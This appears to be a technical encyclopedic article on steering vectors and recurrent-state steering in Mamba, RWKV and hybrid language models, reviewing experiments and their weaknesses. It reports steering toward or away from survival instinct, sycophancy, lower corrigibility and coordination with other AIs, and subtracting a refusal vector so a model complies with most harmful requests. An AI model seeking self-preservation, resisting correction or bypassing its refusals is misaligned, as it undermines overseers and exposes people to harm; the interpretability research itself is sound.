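# Steering vectors and state steering in recurrent and state-space language models

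## Steering vectors and the recurrent state

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed direction in the space of activations. Adding it while the model runs changes how the model behaves, for instance by making it refuse more requests or agree more with the user, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Researchers developed the method on transformers, the architecture of most large language models, which keep a record of every earlier token. Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV store what they retain of the text in a fixed-size memory called the recurrent state. Steering vectors work on these models too, and researchers can also intervene on the recurrent state, which transformers do not have.

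### The residual stream

For each token position a model holds a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, write the step from one layer to the next as

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the residual stream at layer l and F_l is whatever that layer computes. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and turns it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The formula holds for transformers and for modern recurrent models alike. Since layers only add, a vector inserted halfway up stays in the sum to the top unless a later layer happens to cancel it, and all later layers compute their own contributions from the altered total.

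Each token position has its own residual stream. A layer needs a token-mixing part, or mixer, to bring in information from earlier tokens. The mixer is attention in a transformer and a recurrence in Mamba or RWKV. The mixer output is what the mixer produces, before the layer adds it to the residual stream.

### Contrastive activation addition

The usual method for finding a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts with pairs of prompts that contain the same two-option question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One question for the behaviour "corrigibility", a willingness to accept modification, asks whether the model would consent to a change that makes it use more slang. Option A accepts and option B declines, so the positive prompt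 ends in A and the negative prompt ends in B. The dataset covers six other behaviours: coordination with other AIs, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

The researcher runs the model on both prompts, records the residual stream at the answer letter in some layer L, and averages the differences:

v = mean over pairs of [ a_L(question, positive answer) − a_L(question, negative answer) ]

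Here a_L stands for the activation at layer L. With paired prompts this is the same as subtracting the mean negative activation from the mean positive one, hence the name "difference of means". Steering then replaces h with

h' = h + m·v

where m is the multiplier. Its size sets the strength of the push and its sign the direction, towards the behaviour or away from it.

A two-dimensional example shows why the method needs many pairs. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations encodes the letter the prompt ends in, and the second encodes the behaviour. In one pair, A is the answer that shows the behaviour, and the positive activation (3, 2) minus the negative activation (1, 0) gives (2, 2). In another pair, B is the answer that shows it, and (1, 3) minus (3, 1) gives (−2, 2). The mean difference is v = (0, 2), so the letter has cancelled and the behaviour remains. If A had always been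 the answer that showed the behaviour, v would have encoded the letter as well. This matters in practice because Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer position always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the layers.

Adding v to a new activation, (2, 1), with a multiplier of 1 moves it to (2, 3), and a multiplier of −1 moves it to (2, −1). A vector of equal length in an unrelated direction, say (2, 0), would move it to (4, 1) without changing the behaviour coordinate. A matched random control compares the effects of two such vectors. If a random vector of the same length had the same effect on the output, the direction of v would not explain v's effect.

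Researchers choose the layer and the multiplier by trial. Panickssery and colleagues swept over all layers with multipliers of −1 and 1, measured the change on 50 held-out questions, and settled on layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. An older method, Activation Addition, took its vector from a single pair of prompts and added it only at the first token position. The difference between adding a vector once and adding it at every token matters much more in a model with a recurrent state.

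CAA assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a roughly straight direction in activation space. It adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the activation was before, and Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes this vector as a learned bias. If the behaviour does not correspond to such a direction, one constant vector will approximate it badly. CAA also does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises. In the toy case, an activation of (2, 5) would move to (2, 7) although it was already far along the behaviour's direction.

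### A cache that grows and a state that does not

In an attention layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token and stores both in its key-value cache. For each new token, the layer also computes a query vector, compares it with all the stored keys, converts the matches into weights, and returns the weighted average of the stored values. The cache keeps a separate entry for each token, so it grows with the text. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, one 33-billion-parameter transformer from October 2026 needs 208 KiB of cache per token. At its full context of 524,288 tokens, that comes to 104 GiB.

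A recurrent layer has no such cache. It updates a fixed number of values at each token and discards the token. Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the context at all, while a recurrent model is efficient but only as good as its compression. For layers that store values under keys, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that the layer's dimension limits the number of mutually perpendicular keys, so stored items begin to interfere with one another once a text has more tokens than this limit.

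A steering edit to a transformer's residual stream at one position can affect later tokens only through the keys and values cached for that position, which are stored alongside those for every other position. In a recurrent model, the same edit enters the single state that the model uses to process all later tokens, but it fades as the model updates that state.

### The Mamba update

Mamba belongs to the state-space models (SSMs), recurrent architectures with a linear rule for updating the state. For one layer the rule is

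s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t + D x_t

where x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t the state after that token, and y_t the readout from which the layer forms its mixer output. A_t holds the decay factors, the numbers by which the old state shrinks at each token. B_t governs what the new token writes, C_t what the layer retrieves, and D passes the input straight to the output without touching the state.

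*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) describes which of these terms vary from token to token. The layer computes the step size Δ_t, a write term and the readout C_t from the current input, while the matrix A and the skip term D are fixed after training. The decay A_t = exp(Δ_t A) still depends on the input through Δ_t, which also multiplies the write term to give B_t.

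The step size therefore controls both forgetting and writing. For a state entry with A = −1, a token with a step size of 0.1 leaves exp(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of the old content in place and is written with a weight of 0.1. A token with a step size of 2 leaves about 14 per cent and is written with a weight of 2. A large step thus nearly resets the state in favour of the current token, while a small step leaves the state almost unchanged. Mamba-2, the successor, simplifies the decay to a single number for each head (one of several parallel units in a layer).

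A Mamba layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from x_t alone. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) stress in *Beyond State Capacity* that any wider context must reach x_t through the layers below before it can affect what the layer writes. A vector added to the residual stream before a Mamba layer therefore changes the content that enters the state and, through these coefficients, how strongly that content enters, how much older content survives and what the layer retrieves. A vector added directly to the state does not change that layer's coefficients for the current token.

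Besides the state, each Mamba layer carries information forward through a short convolution, which mixes in the last few tokens directly.

### RWKV and the delta rule

RWKV (for "receptance weighted key value") is a separate line of recurrent models, and its state has changed shape over the versions. In RWKV-4, the version of Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, the state is a vector, and each channel keeps a running sum of values:

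s_t = e^(−w) ⊙ s_(t−1) + e^(k_t) ⊙ v_t

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A second running sum adds up only the weights e^(k_t). Dividing the first sum by the second gives a weighted average of past values, apart from a special term for the current token. The decay factor e^(−w) differs between channels but is fixed after training, so each channel of RWKV-4's state decays at the same rate whatever the text contains.

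From version 5 the state is a matrix for each head. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, list the update rules side by side, and for RWKV-6 the rule amounts to

S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w_t) + v_t k_tᵀ

RWKV-5 uses the same rule with a constant decay w, while in RWKV-6 the decay depends on the input. The last term is an outer product, which makes the matrix a lookup table. For example, if the key is (1, 0) and the value is (2, 5), the outer product is a matrix with (2, 5) as its first column and zeros in the second. Multiplying this matrix by the query (1, 0) returns the value (2, 5), and multiplying it by (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

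The weakness of this rule appears when a key comes back. If a later token has the key (1, 0) and the value (4, 1), the table will return the sum, (6, 6), which is neither value. Decay can shrink the older value, but it shrinks what lies under the other keys too. The delta rule deals with this by removing part of what the table holds under the current key before writing. Gated DeltaNet, the architecture of Yang and colleagues, combines it with decay:

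S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here α_t is the decay factor and β_t is the write gate. Both depend on the input and lie between 0 and 1. Without decay (α_t = 1), if the entry is (2, 5) and the new value is (4, 1), a write gate of 0 leaves the entry unchanged, 0.5 moves it halfway to the new value, giving (3, 3), and 1 replaces it with (4, 1). The layer thus adds a fraction of the error to the state, where the error is the difference between the new value and the one the table would have returned.

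The write gate in this formula is a single number that sets both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) point this out in *Gated DeltaNet-2* and propose separate gates. RWKV-7 also adopted a form of the delta rule, with a 64 × 64 state per head. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the state is a 128 × 128 matrix at any text length (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

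### Recurrent and hybrid models in late 2026

Language models without any attention exist at moderate sizes. RWKV-4 reached 14 billion parameters, and Falcon-Mamba, a common subject of experiments, has 7 billion. The large models that use recurrence in late 2026 are hybrids, in which most of the token-mixing layers are recurrent and a minority keep attention. A fixed-size state cannot hold each earlier token as a separate entry, explains Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, and the remaining attention layers give the model direct access to individual tokens. Raschka's gallery records these layer counts:

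| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 |
| Ling 3.0, 72-layer version | 63 Kimi Delta Attention | 9 |
| GLM, 320-billion-parameter model of August 2026 | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 |
| Olala v1.0 Mini | 29 Mamba-3 | 7 |

Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet by giving each channel its own decay factor. Recurrent layers save a lot of memory. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super backbone, for example, needs 8 KiB of cache per token. IBM's Granite models also contain Mamba layers, and the research model Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. But GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, uses attention throughout, as do new models from Mistral and Tencent.

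### Where one can intervene

Recurrent models, like transformers, have a residual stream where a steering vector can be added. The CAA formula, h' = h + m·v, applies there unchanged. The added vector affects the recurrent state indirectly, by changing the inputs to the layers above.

A steering vector can also be added to the mixer output. This is arithmetically the same as adding it to the residual stream immediately afterwards, because the layer adds the mixer output to the residual stream. But the residual stream contains contributions from all the layers below, while the mixer output contains only what one layer has just computed, so a difference of means taken at one site will generally not match one taken at the other.

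State steering edits the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced the term, apply the CAA recipe to states. They average the state over examples that show the behaviour, subtract the average over examples that show its opposite, and add a multiple of the difference to s_t. The edit enters the recurrence, so it can influence later tokens even if it is made only once. Wang and Reid (2026) also rely on this property for their interventions in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. In a hybrid model, the state is only part of the memory, and editing it does not change the keys and values already in the attention layers' cache.

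*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) steers a model through its write gate, raising or lowering β_t at selected prompt tokens so that they are written more or less strongly into the state. This changes the weight of what the text already contains, without adding a new direction. Mamba's nearest equivalent is the step size Δ_t, but raising it also speeds up the decay of everything already in the state. Gated DeltaNet has a separate decay factor, α_t, so a researcher can change β_t without changing α_t.

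## Contrastive activation addition on Mamba and RWKV, compared with transformers

CAA needs only a residual stream, so it can be run unchanged on recurrent models. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues tested it on recurrent models and on transformers of similar size. They expected CAA to work on recurrent models without adaptation, and suspected that it would work better there than on transformers because a recurrent model compresses its context into a single state. CAA did work on the recurrent models, but they responded somewhat less than the transformers, and the experiment's design makes it unclear whether the architecture is the reason.

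### The experiment

Paulo and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The smaller pair is Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer. Both were pretrained on SlimPajama, and Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on OpenHermes 2.5, a chat dataset, so the two differ mainly in architecture. The larger pair is RWKV-v5 7B, which they also fine-tuned on OpenHermes, and Llama-2-7B-chat, which was already tuned for chat. They left out StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, because it contains attention layers.

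Paulo and colleagues used questions from the CAA dataset, which covers seven behaviours and gives two answer options per question. For every behaviour and layer, they computed a difference of means at the answer letter. They added it with multipliers usually between −3 and 3, and measured the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

In the original method, Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length. Paulo and colleagues instead kept the raw lengths, because activations differ so much in size between models that vectors of equal length have different effects.

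The vector's raw length is meaningful because it is the distance between the average negative activation and the average positive one. A multiplier of 1 therefore moves the first average exactly onto the second, whatever the scale of the model's activations. If the negative activations average 1 along the vector's direction and the positive ones average 3, a multiplier of 1 moves a typical negative activation to 3. A multiplier of 3 moves it to 7, which may lie well outside the range later layers normally receive.

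### Results

Steering was strongest at the middle layers in all four models. The largest change in probability was 0.15 on Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 on BTLM, for hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many behaviours. Steering hardly changed sycophancy or refusal in either model.

In the larger pair, RWKV also responded less than Llama, and sycophancy and refusal were again among the behaviours with weak responses. But positive and negative multipliers had consistent effects across RWKV's layers, while in Llama a larger multiplier sometimes produced a smaller change.

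*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), the AAAI conference version, reports the same figures of 0.15 and 0.2. It corrects a caption that gave Llama's size as 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and explains more clearly how the plotted effects were chosen.

The original CAA experiments provide a second baseline for Llama-2-7B-chat. Panickssery and colleagues steered it at layer 13 and recorded the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 test questions for each behaviour:

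| Behaviour | Multiplier −1 | No steering | Multiplier +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

The largest changes on Llama, 0.45 for coordination and 0.44 for corrigibility, are about three times the largest change on Mamba. But Llama is a bigger model with different training, and the vectors had different lengths, so the ratio does not measure the effect of architecture. The table also confirms that Llama's response can be irregular, since the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer whether Panickssery and colleagues added or subtracted it.

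### Weaknesses of the comparison

For each multiplier, Paulo and colleagues plotted only the layer with the most favourable result, which was the highest probability of the behaviour for a positive multiplier and the lowest for a negative one. This produces an apparent effect even where there is none. Suppose a vector adds only noise, and the changes measured at five layers are −0.04, −0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.03. The plot would show 0.03 for the positive multiplier and, with similar noise, −0.04 for the negative one, so the curve would slope in the right direction even though the vector did nothing useful.

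This inflation affects both models in a pair, but it grows with the number of layers, so it may differ between them. It also makes the smallest effects, for sycophancy and refusal, hard to distinguish from zero. Because the best layer can change with the multiplier, the curve may not describe any single intervention. A matched random control with the same layer selection would have shown how much of the effect comes from that selection.

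The two headline figures are maxima over both behaviours and layers, and they come from different behaviours. The gap of 0.05 between them is also small for test sets of this size. If the change in probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, its mean over 50 questions would have a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between two models would then have a standard error of about 0.04 if their errors were unrelated, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

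The strength of the push is another problem. A multiplier of 2 means twice the gap between the averages, but this gap may be a large fraction of the activation's length in one model and a small fraction in another. For a small push, the change in the model's score is roughly proportional to the multiplier:

change ≈ m (g·v)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. Doubling m doubles the change, and reversing its sign reverses the change. A large push leaves the range where this holds, and the response bends or turns back. So if RWKV's vectors were short relative to its activations, RWKV would respond both less and more steadily than Llama over the same range of multipliers. One difference in scale could explain both findings. Paulo and colleagues do not report the ratio of the vector's length to the activation's length, which would allow a fairer comparison.

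The 7-billion-parameter models also differ in their training. Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and its developers then used human feedback to make it helpful and safe, as Braun describes. After pretraining, RWKV was tuned only on OpenHermes. Safety training teaches a model to refuse, so it may well account for Llama's stronger response to the refusal vector. The smaller pair supports this explanation, because those two models had matching training data and steering barely changed refusal in the transformer either.

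Paulo and colleagues report no measure of fluency or general ability under steering. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, with the questions cut down to two options. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With multipliers of −1 and 1, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and they do not regard this effect as significant. But guessing would score 0.5, so the fall to 0.57, which followed from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Larger multipliers also made the model's free text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range they used.

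Damage of this kind can look like successful steering. A model that can no longer process a question correctly may give A and B nearly equal probabilities. If the answer that shows the behaviour had a probability of 0.34 before steering, as it does for survival instinct in Llama, it would rise by 0.16 to about 0.5, and that increase is roughly the size of the largest effect on Mamba. Mamba's starting probability may have been different, and there is no evidence that steering damaged it this way, but the published results don't rule it out.

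A model's choice between two letters does not always predict the text it writes. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate Llama's free answers on a ten-point scale. The sycophancy vector changed the scores as intended, from 0.26 at a multiplier of −1 to 0.58 at 0 and 1.26 at 1. The refusal vector had almost no effect, with scores of 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62, although it had moved the multiple-choice answers a good deal. CAA might therefore still make Mamba's and RWKV's free text more sycophantic, despite the weak sycophancy result on those models.

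### CAA is unreliable on transformers too

Weak responses to steering vectors are common in transformers, and the dataset often explains them better than the model does. For example, when Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to choose the sycophantic answers to the sycophancy questions, it reached only 44 per cent accuracy on the test questions. If changing all the weights does not produce the behaviour in this format, a single vector is unlikely to have much effect.

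Braun tested CAA on the same Llama model with 36 datasets, each for a different behaviour. On average, steering shifted the answers in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions (3 to 50 per cent, depending on the dataset) it lowered the score of the answer it should have favoured. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. None was consistently better, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions.

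The best predictor was how well the differences from the individual prompt pairs agreed. When they point in many directions they largely cancel in the mean, which leaves a short vector. If they all have the same length d, then

|v| / d = average cosine between the individual differences and v

In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the datasets that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst. If the differences within a dataset are all the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 for the best datasets and less than 0.25 for the worst. A cosine of 0.25 is an angle of about 76 degrees, close to a right angle.

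When the differences for a behaviour disagree, the resulting vector fits most questions badly and is also short. If it is left at its raw length, the same multiplier changes the activations less. Rescaling would correct the length but not the direction. Both problems may have weakened steering for sycophancy and refusal on Mamba and RWKV, but Paulo and colleagues do not report how well the differences agreed.

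Newer transformers show the same dependence on the data. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, applied CAA to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the slope of a line through the model's average preference for the desired answer, plotted against the multiplier. They then looked for properties of the activations that predict this slope. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

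SNR = |v|² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

For the vector (0, 2), the numerator is 4. If each group has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 2, and the two groups are easy to tell apart. If each has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 0.25, and the groups overlap heavily even though the vector is the same.

Across all models and datasets, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 within single models, and was still 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset or for the layer. In artificial activations they built with a known behaviour direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction. This suggests that CAA often fails because the data yield the wrong vector. However, the evidence is correlational, and the experiments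 cover only multiple-choice questions and don't test fluency.

Measuring the same signal-to-noise ratio in recurrent models would make the comparison with them more informative. The ratio does not change if all of a model's activations double in size, so it can be compared across models with different activation scales. If Mamba and BTLM had the same ratio for a behaviour but Mamba responded less to equally strong steering, that would suggest the difference comes from how Mamba's layers process the vector. If Mamba's ratio were lower, the vector itself would be the more likely cause.

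### How a steering vector acts through attention

CAA carries over to recurrent models even though they mix information between tokens differently from transformers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) offers a likely reason, based on a study of refusal in three transformers: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. A steering vector can alter the queries and keys, and therefore the attention scores, which are the weights on earlier tokens. It can also alter the values.

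To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues ran the model twice for every token it generated. In the first run they left out the steering vector and stored the attention scores of every layer. In the second they added the vector but used the stored scores, so the vector could change the values but not the scores. In another experiment they froze the values in the same way.

The experiments used the refusal vector in both directions, to suppress refusal on harmful requests and to induce it on harmless ones, and measured how often the model answered without refusing. Freezing the scores changed this rate by 8.83 percentage points on average, while freezing the values changed it by 64 points. For example, Gemma complied with 80 per cent of harmful requests when the refusal vector was subtracted, 74 per cent when the scores were also frozen, and 6 per cent when the values were frozen instead.

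A short calculation shows why the values can do so much without the scores. For one attention head, let a_i be the weight on token i, and let W be the matrix that turns a residual stream vector into the head's output. If the same vector m·v is added at every token, and one leaves out the normalisation before the layer, the output becomes

Σ a_i W(h_i + m·v) = Σ a_i W h_i + m·W v

because the weights a_i add up to 1. The head's output thus gains the fixed term m·W v, whichever tokens the head attends to. Cheng and colleagues call the corresponding vector, with the normalisation weights included, the steering value vector. When they removed only this direct contribution, the rate changed by 47 points, or about 73 per cent of the change from freezing the values altogether.

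Like attention, recurrent layers build their output from a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens. In RWKV-4 this sum is a weighted average, so the calculation is nearly the same as for attention, apart from a special term for the current token. In Mamba and later versions of RWKV, the weights depend on how strongly each token is written to the state and how quickly the state decays, and they need not add up to 1. A constant steering vector still adds a term to the output, but the size of that term varies from token to token and, in Mamba, can also vary between channels. The main way that steering acts through attention therefore has a close counterpart in recurrent layers. These layers lack attention scores, but the scores contribute little to steering in transformers.

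The analogy has limits. In Mamba, the added vector also affects the step size and the write and readout terms. A Mamba version of Cheng and colleagues' experiment would hold these at their unsteered values, which Paulo and colleagues did not attempt. Transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When Cheng and colleagues removed the vector's direct effect on these layers, the rate changed by 45 points. RWKV has a similar component, but a pure Mamba model does not, as Bosco and Srinivasan point out. The lack of these layers could be one reason for Mamba's weaker response, but nobody has shown this.

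It is also unclear whether the account extends beyond refusal, the only behaviour that Cheng and colleagues studied. Refusal is one of the behaviours that Paulo and colleagues could hardly steer in their smaller pair of models. This may be partly because they read the vector from the residual stream, since Bosco and Srinivasan later controlled refusal in Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 with directions read at the mixer output.

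The calculation for attention assumes that the vector is present at every token, and Cheng and colleagues did steer the prompt as well as the answer. But Paulo and colleagues say they added the vector at every position during generation. In a two-option question the model picks the letter almost at once, so the vector would have entered the recurrent state at only a few tokens before the choice. For a Mamba state entry with A = −1 and a constant step size of 0.1, a steady input of 1 contributes 0.1 after one token, about 0.66 after ten, and about 1.05 in the long run. The multiple-choice results thus mostly reflect the vector's immediate effect, before it has built up in the slowly changing parts of the state.

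## Adding a steering vector to the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues also edited the recurrent state directly, in the same fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B that they had steered through the residual stream with CAA. State steering worked on the two-option questions, but combining it with residual-stream steering added little. In a separate demonstration, a single edit to RWKV's state changed the language, mood or style of a whole story.

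### Computing the state vector

State steering follows the same procedure as CAA. Paulo and colleagues computed the difference of means, u, for each layer's state at the answer letter, then steered by replacing the state s with s + m·u, where m is a multiplier. According to the conference version of their paper, each Mamba layer has two state tensors, one for the short convolution and one for the SSM. In RWKV-v5, a layer's state is the set of matrices in its heads.

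The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the answer letter, so their states are identical up to that point too. Only the last token makes a difference. In RWKV-v5, where the decay is constant, all the older content cancels, and each pair contributes

S₊ − S₋ = v₊ k₊ᵀ − v₋ k₋ᵀ

where the signs mark the positive and negative answers. In Mamba, the decay depends on the token, so some older content remains in the difference if the letters A and B have different step sizes. As in ordinary CAA, the trace of the letter itself cancels only if the letters are balanced, and *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes randomising them for this reason.

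Residual steering adds the same vector to every activation, but the effect of a state edit depends on what the layer retrieves. For a query q, the edited RWKV matrix returns

(S + m·U) q = S q + m·U q

Suppose both letters have the key (1, 0), the positive answer has the value (2, 5), and the negative answer has the value (2, 1). Then the first column of U is (0, 4) and the second is (0, 0). With a multiplier of 1, adding U to the state adds (0, 4) to the output for the query (1, 0) and leaves the output for the query (0, 1) unchanged.

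### Why a compressed state might be easier to steer

Changing what a transformer has stored about a whole text could mean editing many cache entries, whereas a recurrent layer has a single state to edit. Paulo and colleagues therefore expected the state to give them another way to steer the model.

Compression could also make steering harder. Stored items share entries in the state, so an edit meant for one of them changes the retrieval of others. In the example above, anything else stored under the key (1, 0) would also be retrieved with an extra (0, 4).

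The vectors from the two-option questions make little direct use of the recurrent state's compression of the text. In RWKV-v5, they contain only what the model wrote to the state at a single token, not a summary of the whole text. Lower layers may have gathered information from the question into that token's representation, but a transformer's residual stream can hold such information too.

### Results on the two-option questions

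State steering alone changed the probability of the behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Adding the residual vector as well made the change slightly larger, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Mamba's responses on survival instinct were very irregular, and combining the vectors slightly lowered the response in that case.

Paulo and colleagues plot these effects without giving their values. Residual steering changed Mamba's probabilities by at most 0.15, so a slight gain over it is probably a few percentage points. They do not describe a question-by-question comparison of the conditions, which could establish whether a gain that small is real. They also do not compare the state vector with a random edit of the same size, so some of the effect of state steering may come from disturbing the model's memory in general.

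### Why the two effects do not add up

Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the state as well as the residual stream adds little because residual steering already influences the state. The way they compute the two vectors makes this plausible. With a multiplier of 1, the residual vector moves a typical negative activation onto a typical positive one. If this happens just below a recurrent layer, the layer writes to its state roughly what it would for a positive answer rather than a negative one. The difference between those two writes is approximately the state vector. The match is imperfect because a layer's writes are not a linear function of its input, and because Paulo and colleagues measure the vectors at the answer letter but must steer before the model has chosen one.

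A shared route can explain why the joint effect of two edits is smaller than the sum of their separate effects only if the response also levels off. Suppose the answer depends on one coordinate of the state, and each edit raises that coordinate by 1.5, so together they raise it by 3. If the effect on the answer is proportional to the coordinate, the two effects add up exactly. If the effect levels off once the coordinate reaches 2, the separate effects are 1.5 each but the joint effect is only 2. A response that levels off near the model's output would give the same result even for edits with entirely separate routes.

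Probabilities level off because they cannot exceed 1, but this explains little at the effect sizes seen on Mamba. If a model starts at 0.5 and either edit alone raises the probability to 0.65, adding the two effects in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) gives about 0.78. The joint effect would be 0.28, close to the sum of 0.30. The shortfall is larger near the limits. If the model starts at 0.8 and either edit alone raises the probability to 0.9, both together would raise it to 0.95, a joint effect of 0.15 instead of 0.20.

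One of Wang and Reid's tests on Mamba-1 showed an extreme ceiling effect. Residual edits brought a chosen word into the model's top five predictions on all 446 trials, so adding a state edit could not raise the success rate. State edits alone succeeded on 32 of the same trials.

The choice of layers could also produce the pattern. If Paulo and colleagues again took the most favourable layer for each multiplier, chance would inflate the sum of the separate effects twice but the joint effect only once. Two useless edits might then each appear to have an effect of 0.03, and their combination might also appear to have an effect of 0.03 instead of 0.06, even if the edits did not interact.

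None of this explains why the combination lowered the response on survival instinct. If both edits act through the same route and the response levels off, adding the second edit should leave the response unchanged rather than lower it. The two edits together change the activations more than either does alone, and may take them outside the range where later layers work normally. The edits may also interfere with each other, as on Mamba-3, where Wang and Reid found that a joint edit can undo a change that the state edit makes on its own.

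Testing Paulo and colleagues' explanation would require stopping the residual vector from changing the state. A researcher could run the model without steering, then with each vector alone, and store the states of all layers each time. Further runs would use these stored states in place of the ones the model computes. In Mamba, the stored states must include the convolution's state.

| Stored states from | Residual vector added in this run | Effect measured |
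|---|---|---|
| Unsteered run | Yes | Residual steering outside the state |
| Run with the residual vector | No | Residual steering through the state |
| Run with the state vector | No | State steering alone |
| Run with the state vector | Yes | Both, but the residual vector cannot change the state |

If the explanation is right, the effect in the second row should be large, and the effect in the last row should be close to the sum of the first and third. If the last row falls short of that sum, the response must be levelling off somewhere other than in the states. Choosing the layer and multipliers on separate questions prevents selection from causing a shortfall, and measuring effects in log-odds prevents the limits of probability from causing one.

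Another useful test would be to double the residual vector's multiplier without editing the state. If the effect falls short of doubling by a similar amount, combined residual and state steering may act like any other large intervention. Paulo and colleagues ran none of these tests. Wang and Reid did make residual, state and joint edits on the same trials, but they also write that mediation, in which an effect passes through an intermediate step, would need its own causal test.

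### One edit and a whole story

Paulo and colleagues prompted RWKV-v5 7B with "Tell me a story about dogs". They computed each state vector from a single pair of short instructions, such as "Use French." and "Write in English." They added the vector once, at the last token before the reply, whereas their residual steering added one at every token.

Unlike the two-option prompts, the instructions in a pair differ in most of their words, so the state vector can cover a whole instruction. If RWKV-v5 reads a text X and then a text Y of n tokens, the state of one head is

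S(X, Y) = S(X) diag(w)ⁿ + S(Y)

provided that the keys and values for Y do not depend on X. This is roughly true in the lowest layers and less so higher up. Adding the state for "Use French." to the state after the request is therefore a little like having the model read the instruction before the request, but without the decay in between. Subtracting the state for "Write in English." removes some of what the two instructions have in common and pushes the model away from English.

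Paulo and colleagues published these samples:

| Instruction added | Instruction subtracted | Multiplier | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | A confused story about dogs in a suburb, with wolves in the distance |
| French | English | 0.5 | A French story about a dog called Harry |
| Hate | Love | 1 | Sullen, unfriendly dogs with scorched fur |
| Love | Hate | 1 | A family with two dogs, and a lesson about the power of love |
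| Text message | Novel | 1 | A short message about new AirPods, with a hashtag about a happy dog |
| Text message | Novel | 2 | "U ok?" |
| Aggressive lecture | Friendliness | 1 | A rant from a busy dog who wants some peace |
| Formal language | Casual language | 2 | An ornate, rambling tale about a royal healer in an invented land |
| Formal language | Casual language | −2 | A simple story about a boy and two dogs |

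The French story is the best evidence that the edit works. A model is very unlikely to answer an English request in French by chance or because of a random disturbance to its state, so even one sample shows that a single edit can convey a specific instruction. The French is mostly fluent, though one detail makes no sense (Harry eats his fries with a screen in the bowl). The stories about love and the boy are much weaker evidence, because the model might well have written something similar without steering.

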